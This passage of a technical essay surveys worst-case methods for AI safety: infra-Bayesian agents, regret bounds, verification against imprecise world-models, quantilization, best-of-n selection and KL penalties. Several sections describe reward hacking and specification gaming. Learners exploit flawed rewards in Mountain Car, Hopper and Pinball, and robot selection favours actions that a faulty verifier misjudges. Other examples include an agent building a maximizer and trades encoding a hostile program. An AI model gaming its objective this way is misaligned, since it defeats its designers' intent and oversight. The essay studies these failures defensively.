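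The designer's choice of mixture matters a great deal. In a classical mixture, the hypothesis that everything is lost whatever the agent does has no effect on the agent's choice, because it contributes the same amount to every option. In a Knightian mixture, that hypothesis becomes the worst case for every option, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The theory permits both, and the designer has to judge which uncertainties to assign weights to.

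### Keeping to the plan

Worst-case reasoning causes trouble when an agent updates its beliefs partway through a plan. Kosoy and Appel's introduction illustrates this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, the agent gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

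Before the toss, a plan of always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while a plan of matching the coin is worth 1 and 0.25. Always saying "tails" has the best worst case of any deterministic plan, 0.5. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, then compares worst cases again, either answer could yield 0. The agent is now indifferent between them and no longer has a reason to carry out its plan.

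Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is an offset. If f gives the return from each history, the affine measure's value for f is λE_μ[f] + b. The agent's belief state is a set of affine measures, and the lower expectation of f is the smallest such value in the set.

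When the agent observes something, it applies this update to every member of the set:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the return the agent would get from each history. The first part restricts μ to the histories that remain possible, without scaling it back up to a total of 1. The second part adds the expected return from the eliminated histories to the offset. The agent then applies the same rescaling to the whole set, which leaves the ranking of its options unchanged.

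In the coin example, both environments start with λ = 1 and b = 0. When the coin lands heads, each keeps a total probability of 0.5. The agent had planned to say "tails" if the coin landed tails, which had probability 0.5 in both environments. That would have yielded 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so the offsets b are now 0.5 and 0.25.

| After heads, the agent says | First environment, separate update | Second environment, separate update | Worst case | First environment, with offset | Second environment, with offset | Worst case |
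|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the offsets, each plan has the same value it had before the toss, so the agent ranks the two plans as it did then and says "tails".

Without rescaling, a distribution that gave the observation a low probability also has less influence on later choices. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 1% can change the value of the remaining options by at most 0.01, while one that gave it 50% can change that value by up to 0.5. An agent that updates each distribution separately loses this difference.

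An agent that has seen heads still considers what it would have earned on tails, which may seem odd. The usual defence is that guarantees about learning cover the whole course of events as judged from the beginning, so an agent that abandons its plan halfway loses the guarantee. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore the eliminated branches because they add the same constant to each of its options. The drawback is that the update depends on g, so two agents with the same evidence and different goals end up with different belief states, and a designer can't build the beliefs first and add the goals later.

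### What such an agent can learn

Consistency alone doesn't show that the agent will learn anything useful. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on learning for an agent that faces the same kind of decision T times. The agent has a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. At least one hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round the agent acts, and an adversary then picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action. The adversary can take the whole history into account and can choose a different distribution each time.

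Regret is a learner's shortfall against some standard. The standard here is V\*, the best worst-case value available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do:

V\* = max over actions a of min over distributions P in M(a) of E_P[reward]

where M(a) is the set that the true hypothesis M assigns to a. The regret after T rounds is T × V\* minus the agent's expected total reward, calculated for the adversary that makes it largest.

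Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change every round. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so V\* is 0.4, and an agent that knows the ranges and always pulls arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have paid 70% of the time throughout. The more common standard compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, and by that standard the agent would then have lost 0.3 a round whenever arm 2 was paying only 40% of the time. Appel and Kosoy use the weaker standard because, in some problems with several steps, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

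The weaker standard is less lenient than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that arm 1 pays at least 60% of the time, an agent with low regret against every hypothesis must eventually earn about 0.6 a round or more. So the agent can learn to exploit a friendly environment, provided the class contains a hypothesis that describes how it is friendly.

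For problems in which the hypotheses are linear constraints, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as 1/√T. For environments with a finite number of states S and A actions, where each round is an episode of H steps, they prove that regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both results improve on earlier ones, but they don't analyse how long the computations take.

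*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) removes actions and probabilities to isolate the problem of learning a set. In each round, the learner sees a situation and predicts a set of outcomes. The prediction is correct if the set includes the actual outcome and no outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, the learner might predict where a car will go without knowing anything about the driver. A stationary car may stay put or pull away, but its acceleration is limited.

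Leaving the actual outcome out of a prediction is an overconfidence mistake, and including an impossible outcome is an underconfidence mistake. Kosoy proves that, for any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N.

Even in the first case the constant can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 1,000 hypotheses, and under each hypothesis the outcome must be 1 in one situation, different for each hypothesis, and may be 0 or 1 in all the others. A learner can be forced into 999 mistakes. If each hypothesis predicted a single outcome, the learner could keep its mistakes below ten, because each mistake can eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. Here an observed 0 eliminates only one hypothesis and an observed 1 eliminates none. The learner also gets no signal when it makes an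 underconfidence mistake, since the outcome was in the set it predicted, so it may never find out that it allows for too many possibilities.

### What is hard to compute

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first of these learners that is both fast and has a √T bound. Its actions and outcomes are points in two balls, its reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints linking the action to the average outcome. A technical condition rules out constraints that only graze the edge of the outcome ball. The learner runs in time polynomial in the problem size and T. No learner can beat √T here, apart from logarithmic factors, because the problem includes a standard one with that known limit. Kosoy and Pathak proved a slower T^(2/3) version mostly by themselves, and GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T from their notes.

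The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome it currently regards as possible. It chooses an action with the best worst-case outcome, using a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It repeats the action until the running average of the outcomes is too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. With a penalty of strength ℓ, the total regret is about ℓ log T + T/ℓ, and setting ℓ to √T balances the two terms.

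The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner is optimistic about anything it has not seen. It will try an action with terrible possible outcomes until those outcomes start to appear. This is harmless here because rewards are bounded, every round offers the same actions, and the early losses are spread over a long run. The same behavior would be dangerous with the valve in the plant. The regret bounds therefore don't provide the protection against untried actions that makes worst-case reasoning attractive for safety. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, by contrast, leaves anything new to its mentor.

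Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists think none exists. It becomes hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the available actions form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces), or if the constraints are slightly more complicated. The simplex result is unwelcome because a simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. In all of these cases planning is hard, since even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't efficiently find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

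### A working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. A set of affine measures is usually infinite, but its lower expectations depend only on its corner points, and the update never creates new corners. The program therefore stores only a short list of corners. At each step it calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a fixed menu, samples an action from the policy with the highest one, and updates the list.

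When the researchers gave the agent a single affine measure, it behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed slot machines. On the machine where arm 1's payout rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and arm 2's from 0.4 to 0.8, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2 and loses at most 0.3 a round compared with the best arm. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can lose 0.5 a round, if arm 1's rate is 0.3 and arm 2's is 0.8. However, the Bayesian agents tested were each certain that both rates were at particular ends of their ranges, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

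The most informative experiment uses a two-armed machine with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which and a Knightian mixture for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, and this probability is either right or badly wrong. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected value. Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

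| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior) did about as badly when they had the wrong prior. Their catastrophe rate was 64.5%.

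The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and it doesn't need that prior. But when most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled the worse arm nearly every time, for a total of about 40. Even if each catastrophe added 1,000 to the Bayesian's losses, a catastrophe rate of 1.5% would add only about 15 on average, still well below 40.

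The wrong prior in this test is also extreme. The figures suggest that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, an average loss of 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher usual reward would then avoid the trapped arm whenever it gave a risky world a probability above 4%, the point at which the two arms have equal average rewards (0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3). A prior of 10% or 50% would thus have given much the same protection as having no prior. The experiment shows that an agent without a prior avoids the damage a terrible prior can do, but not that it does better than agents with precise priors in general.

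Aryal and colleagues call the wrong prior misspecified, but every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. The Bayesian had the right hypothesis but gave it too little weight. None of these tests puts the agents in a world like the plant, where all their precise hypotheses are wrong, so the main argument for infra-Bayesianism remains untested in practice.

The team also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and faced no ambiguity.

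All of these problems are small and have no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues list problems with several steps, continuous states and large hypothesis classes as future work. The offset in the update rule is meant to keep plans with several steps consistent, so it has mattered little so far.

### Verifying an agent against an imprecise world-model

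People can also use a set of environments to check an agent that somebody else has built. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind with three parts: a world-model of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world-model. A proof about a single precise model would be worth little if that model were wrong. If the world-model is a set of environments, the proof can cover all of them, and it holds for the real world as long as the real world is in the set.

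Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results are less of a problem for this scheme than for a learner. In the cases where finding the best action is NP-hard, computing the worst case of a given action is still easy, since it only requires minimizing a linear reward under linear constraints. An untrusted system could therefore do the hard search, and a simple verifier could check the worst case of the action it proposes. This reasoning covers single decisions, and a policy that runs for many steps in a complicated environment would be much harder to check.

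As of late 2026, the research linking imprecise probability to this programme still concerns foundations. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, supported Kosoy and Pathak's work, and they cite an introduction to imprecise beliefs that Dalrymple published in July 2026. Kosoy and Pathak present a learner for one family of linear problems, and Aryal and colleagues present an agent for slot machines. The verifier would need a set of environments and a specification of harm written in the same terms. The set would have to contain the real environment and still be narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. Neither team tries to build the set or the specification in its paper.

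## Quantilization as protection against the worst hidden cost

Quantilization needs a trusted source of ordinary behaviour. It doesn't need a collection of world-models that includes the true one, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does, or somebody to specify what counts as harm, as a verifier does. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 for agents whose stated objective leaves out things that people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

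A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by the stated objective, then samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. At q = 0.1 it takes a random action from the best tenth of what the person might have done. At q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer that picks the highest-ranked action the person could have taken.

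Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a and U(a) its score. Sampling from the top fraction makes each action there 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, which is zero or positive and which the objective omits. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q.

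If the hidden cost averages 1 under the base distribution, it averages at most 1/q under the quantilizer, even if nobody knows what the cost is.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans with an average hidden cost of 1, for a total of 1,000. At q = 0.1, the agent draws at random from the top 100. Even if the entire cost falls on those 100 plans, the agent's expected cost is 10, however the cost is divided among them. A maximizer always picks the same plan, so an adversary could put the whole 1,000 on it.

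Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same protection achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Suppose a strategy P must keep its expected cost within 1/q times the base average for every possible cost function. For any plan a, one such function is 1/γ(a) on a and zero on every other plan. Its average is 1 under the base distribution and P(a)/γ(a) under P, so P(a) cannot exceed γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives the best plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

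If the designer knows only the average cost, skipping the very highest-scoring plans lowers the score without improving the bound, because an adversary can move the cost to whichever plans the agent still uses. Skipping them can make sense if the designer also knows that the objective becomes less reliable as scores become more extreme, since those plans are then more likely to exploit a gap in it.

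### A game against whoever sets the cost

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, who later helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, described quantilization as a zero-sum game. The agent chooses a distribution ξ over actions, and an adversary chooses a non-negative cost function whose average under γ is at most 1. The agent's payoff is the expected value of U − ηc, where η sets how large the hidden cost is. The adversary does best by putting the entire cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, so the agent should maximize

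E_ξ[U] − η × max over a of ξ(a)/γ(a).

This is the maxmin rule applied to a set of possible cost functions. The agent's ambiguity is about what its objective omits, whereas in the earlier theorems it was about how the world works.

For a quantilizer, the penalty is η/q. Suppose the 1,000 plans score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100, and η is 0.5. The top 100 plans score about 95 on average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed about 95 − 5 = 90. Imitating the base distribution guarantees a little under 50, and always taking the highest-scoring plan guarantees 100 − 500 = −400. No other strategy guarantees more than the quantilizer, because the adversary can distribute the cost so that each of the top 100 plans is worth about 90 and the rest are worth no more. If η were 0.005, the best q would be 1%. If η were 50 or more, imitating the base distribution would be best.

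A natural choice for η is the average amount, under the base distribution, by which the score overstates an action's true value. The agent's guaranteed payoff is then a lower bound on the true value it can expect. If doing nothing is worth zero and this bound is negative, the agent should do nothing.

### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers a single choice, but most agents make many. If an agent quantilizes two independent decisions separately with q = 1/8, it always ends up in a region that the base distribution reaches only one time in 64. A cost confined to that region could therefore average 64 times what it does under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair of decisions as a single choice keeps the factor at 8, but requires the agent to rank whole sequences of actions.

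*SPoRt* (2025) gives a related bound for agents trained by reinforcement learning. If a safe policy breaks a rule with probability at most ε, and a new policy makes each step at most α times as likely as the safe policy does, then the new policy breaks the rule with probability at most εαᵀ, where T is the number of steps. If ε is one in a million and α is only 1.1, the bound reaches 100% after about 145 steps. *SPoRt* describes the bound as conservative, so the true risk may be much lower.

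Kosoy avoided this growth by assuming that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, each depending only on the state the agent is in at the time. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with earlier time counting for more if the agent discounts the future, and let σ be the base policy. The agent then maximizes

E_{Z_π}[R] − η exp D_∞(Z_π‖Z_σ),

where R is the stated reward and D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the penalty is η times that ratio. If people spend 1% of their time in the server room and the agent would spend 20% of its time there, the penalty is at least 20η. If the agent would ever enter a state that the base policy never reaches, the penalty is infinite. When there are finitely many states, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time, so this version is not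 fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary maximization.

The assumption about costs can fail badly. In an example of Taylor's, an AI decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI's trades form a hostile program, each trade was only twice as likely as under the coin toss, but the whole sequence would almost never arise from coin tosses. A penalty that depends on the state would catch this if the state included the contents of the file. But there would then be so many possible states that a method whose running time is polynomial in their number would be impractical.

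### Omitted value can be good as well as bad

The derivation of the 1/q bound assumes that the hidden cost is never negative, so an action can be worse than its score suggests but not better. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) analyzes the case without this restriction. Carey writes an action's true value as its score plus an omitted value, and assumes that the demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, lose at most k on average through omitted value.

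| Omitted value of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilize | Average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximize or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Best score minus c, or average demonstrated score minus k |
| No limit either way | Imitate | Average demonstrated score minus k |

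Taylor's original setting is the top row with c = 0. Large hidden gains are a problem because they can offset large hidden losses in the average. Suppose the top 100 of the 1,000 plans each have a hidden loss of 9,000 and the other 900 each have a hidden gain of 1,000. The average omitted value is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 9,000 every time. Multiplying the hidden gains and losses by any factor leaves the average at zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

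How serious this problem is depends on the task. A plan for stacking shelves is unlikely to be vastly better than it looks. But the actions of an agent with wide influence may have huge long-run effects, both good and bad. These roughly cancel out in ordinary human behaviour, but may not once a quantilizer selects among actions. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

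Carey also points out that sampling matters. Some methods score each action on a weighted mixture of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations, then choose the one with the highest score. In a continuous space, every individual action has a base probability of zero, so these methods have no lower bound on performance, even if the chosen action looks quite human.

### Where the base distribution and q come from

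The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. It also offers little if the base distribution is random, because almost all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, and q would have to be tiny before the robot made any coffee. But if people operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 that imitates them should succeed nearly always.

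*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the question of where trusted distributions come from and how to set an acceptable level of risk. It compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Its main warning about q is that lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. This is a real problem for a company under commercial pressure, which would see the improvements first. Lowering q also doesn't trade value for risk smoothly. If every high-scoring plan has a severe hidden cost, no small q helps, because the objective itself is at fault.

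The game gives a formula for the best q, but only if the designer knows η. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a quantilizing agent with a fixed threshold and left open the question of when an agent could adapt the threshold as it learns. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 essay by Jeremy Gillen, suggests setting q from a bound on how well the agent's learned objective generalizes, so that the agent optimizes less in unfamiliar situations. The designer could then calculate q instead of guessing it, but the bound would have to hold far from the training data, which would require strong assumptions.

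A different objection is that a cautious agent might build an incautious one. An agent that is content with any good enough result could get it by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if the base distribution makes building a maximizer very unlikely. By the 1/q bound, if people would build one with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so with probability at most one in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two points are compatible, because the bound gives strong protection only when building a maximizer is rare under the base distribution, and a base distribution that describes AI engineers would make building powerful optimizers routine.

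### An optimizer limited to a few bits

In 2021 a critic argued that a quantilizer is essentially a perfect optimizer whose strategy has to fit into about log₂(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 20 bits at q = one in a million. The critic reasoned that a strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up roughly 2^−n of all random strategies, so a quantilizer with q a little below 2^−n must do at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. They also argued that an optimizer with slightly more than n bits can match the quantilizer, because a list of pseudo-random strategies will probably contain one from the top 2^−n within the first few multiples of 2^n entries, and giving its position takes about n bits. They concluded that quantilization was a failure, because MIRI had already judged that restricting an AI's inputs and outputs was not a satisfactory way to control it.

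The equivalence seems right, up to a constant number of bits, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument uses a base distribution of random strategies. If the base distribution is human behaviour instead, the bits only select among things people might do. The remote-controlled coffee robot at q = 0.25 amounts to a human imitator plus two bits of selection, and it is hard to see how two bits could turn coffee-making into a catastrophe. The equivalence is also about how well the two agents score, and agents with equal scores can have different hidden costs.

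The criticism is right about what limits the method. A quantilizer can be much more capable than people only if q is very small, and each extra bit of selection doubles the bound on hidden cost. With 20 bits, the bound is about a million times the base average. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page therefore describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Tests on learned systems

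Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the stated reward was deliberately flawed. In Mountain Car, the reward was how far right the car was, and a reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the learner made it fall over. In Video Pinball, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recorded human games by the stated reward and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction.

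The quantilizers obtained a higher true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three games, but did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not, and in the other two games the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the omitted value, which only Video Pinball had, so it did not cover Hopper, where the method did best. A shortage of data may explain part of this, since the best 1% of the recorded games was about 38 games in Hopper and four in Video Pinball. The networks also only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

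Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to quantilization in common use. A model generates n outputs, a reward model or other verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The winner's hidden cost cannot exceed the total for all n outputs, so on average it is at most n times the base average, the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The quantilizer's output scores slightly higher under that bound, averaging the 95th percentile of the scores when q = 0.1, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

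Best-of-n stays closer to the base model on average than a quantilizer that can multiply a hidden cost by the same amount. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that distance, is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. For n = 10, where both methods can multiply a hidden cost by up to 10, the bound is 1.4 and the quantilizer's divergence is 2.3.

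A larger n eventually makes results worse if the scores are unreliable enough. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Quality fell once n exceeded 16. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for finding the best n needs outputs scored by both the proxy and the true reward, and such outputs are hardest to get for harms nobody has thought of.

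The effect of selecting outputs by a proxy score depends heavily on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a five-output example in which the base model has a true reward of about 0.31. When the proxy overrates outputs that are rare and bad, selection first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, selection lowers the true reward from the start. Quantilization has the same weakness because it only limits how much more likely a bad action becomes, which helps little if the action was already likely.

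*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on physical tasks. A robot policy in simulation proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a verifier chose one by predicting how safe each was and how far it would advance the task. The researchers added errors to the verifier's predictions, either by misplacing objects or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

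| Tasks and verifier | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, accurate verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| One group of human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Placing a banana, arm not responsive enough | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

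The researchers chose the last two rows because they show the problem clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 episodes in the first of these rows and 10 in the second. Across all 60 cases, even selection by a faulty verifier was slightly better than no selection. The theoretical bound isn't useful for this experiment, because an episode can involve 40 choices and the bound grows by a factor of 75 with each one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the related point about language models that a reward model's errors may be milder than the worst case, and that a method that adapts to the actual errors can take advantage of this.

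The robot experiment also shows why a safety filter is not enough. Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that discarded every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe. They tested it on the same recorded situations, varying only the number of candidate actions. When objects were misplaced, the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the rule was more likely to select an action that scored well because the verifier was wrong about it.

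They also tried drawing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, which is closer to quantilization than always taking the top one. With 75 candidates, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm in the verifier's simulation was not responsive enough. The gains were similar when the arm was too responsive, but small when objects were misplaced. The best amount of randomness differed between the three kinds of error, so a designer would need some idea of how the verifier fails before choosing how much to use.

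## KL penalties as protection against a worst-case reward

Few developers train language models by quantilization. The more common way to keep a model close to trusted behaviour is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a base policy. The base policy is usually the same model before this stage of training. If r is the reward, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

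Here π₀ is the base policy, the sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring output. With it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy is the base policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

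π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They read this as a Bayesian update in which the base policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. An output that scores β higher than another has its relative odds multiplied by about 2.7. A large β keeps the policy near the base, and a β near zero gives a maximizer.

### The hidden adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the same objective is a form of worst-case reasoning. Imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the reward of each output. A negative Δ(x) raises the reward. The adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

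Σ π₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 1.

The adversary can reduce the agent's expected reward by at most the KL penalty, β KL(π‖π₀). The quantity E_π[Δ]/β − KL(π‖π₀) is the average, under π, of the logarithm of π₀ exp(Δ/β)/π. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, which here is log Σ π₀ exp(Δ/β), and the constraint makes that zero or less. So E_π[Δ] is at most β KL(π‖π₀), and the adversary reaches this limit by choosing Δ(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)). An agent that maximizes the penalized objective therefore follows the maxmin rule over a set of reward functions.

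Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the base policy chooses each with equal probability, and β is 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

| Policy | Expected reward as stated | KL penalty | Expected reward against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
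| First action with probability 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Base policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Against the best policy, the adversary lowers the reward for the first action by 0.380 and raises the reward for the second by 0.620. Both actions are then worth 0.620, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy.

The adversary had to raise one reward to lower the other. The constraint implies that Δ averages zero or less under the base policy, so the adversary can never reduce the base policy's average reward. The set therefore covers rewards that overrate some outputs and underrate others, but not rewards that overrate the base policy's outputs on average. If the reward is too high by the same amount everywhere, the agent's choice is unaffected, but the guaranteed figure is too high.

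The reward can also overrate a single output by only a limited amount. If the base policy produces the output with probability p, Δ cannot exceed β log(1/p), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million output and a β of 1. In the game that quantilization solves, with an average hidden cost of 1, the adversary could assign the same output a cost of a million. A KL penalty therefore protects against moderate errors but not against a rare output with an enormous hidden cost.

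The penalty does not help much with common outputs either. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, notes that if two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, their relative probability after training depends only on the stated reward. If β is 0.1 and a faulty reward scores the worse of two such outputs 1 higher, the trained policy produces it about 22,000 times as often as the better one.

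### A limit on an average

A quantilizer limits the factor by which any action's probability can increase. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor over everything the new policy does, so a huge increase on a few occasions can add little to the divergence.

If the base policy produces an output once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces it at most once in 100 million. A policy that produces it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy has a KL divergence from the base policy of about 1.7 nats. The quantilizer's divergence is 2.3 nats, so any KL limit loose enough to permit the quantilizer also permits this policy.

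A policy with finite KL divergence from the base policy is guaranteed never to take an action that the base policy never takes. But language models give almost every string of text some positive probability, so this guarantee rarely applies to them.

### When the base policy is an imitation

A language model's base policy predicts what people would write, and it can be wrong about what they would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an optimizer can exploit this. Suppose a model trained to imitate a trusted person gives a small probability to an action the person never takes. If an agent copies this imitator exactly, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite, even though the imitator is a good approximation of the person.

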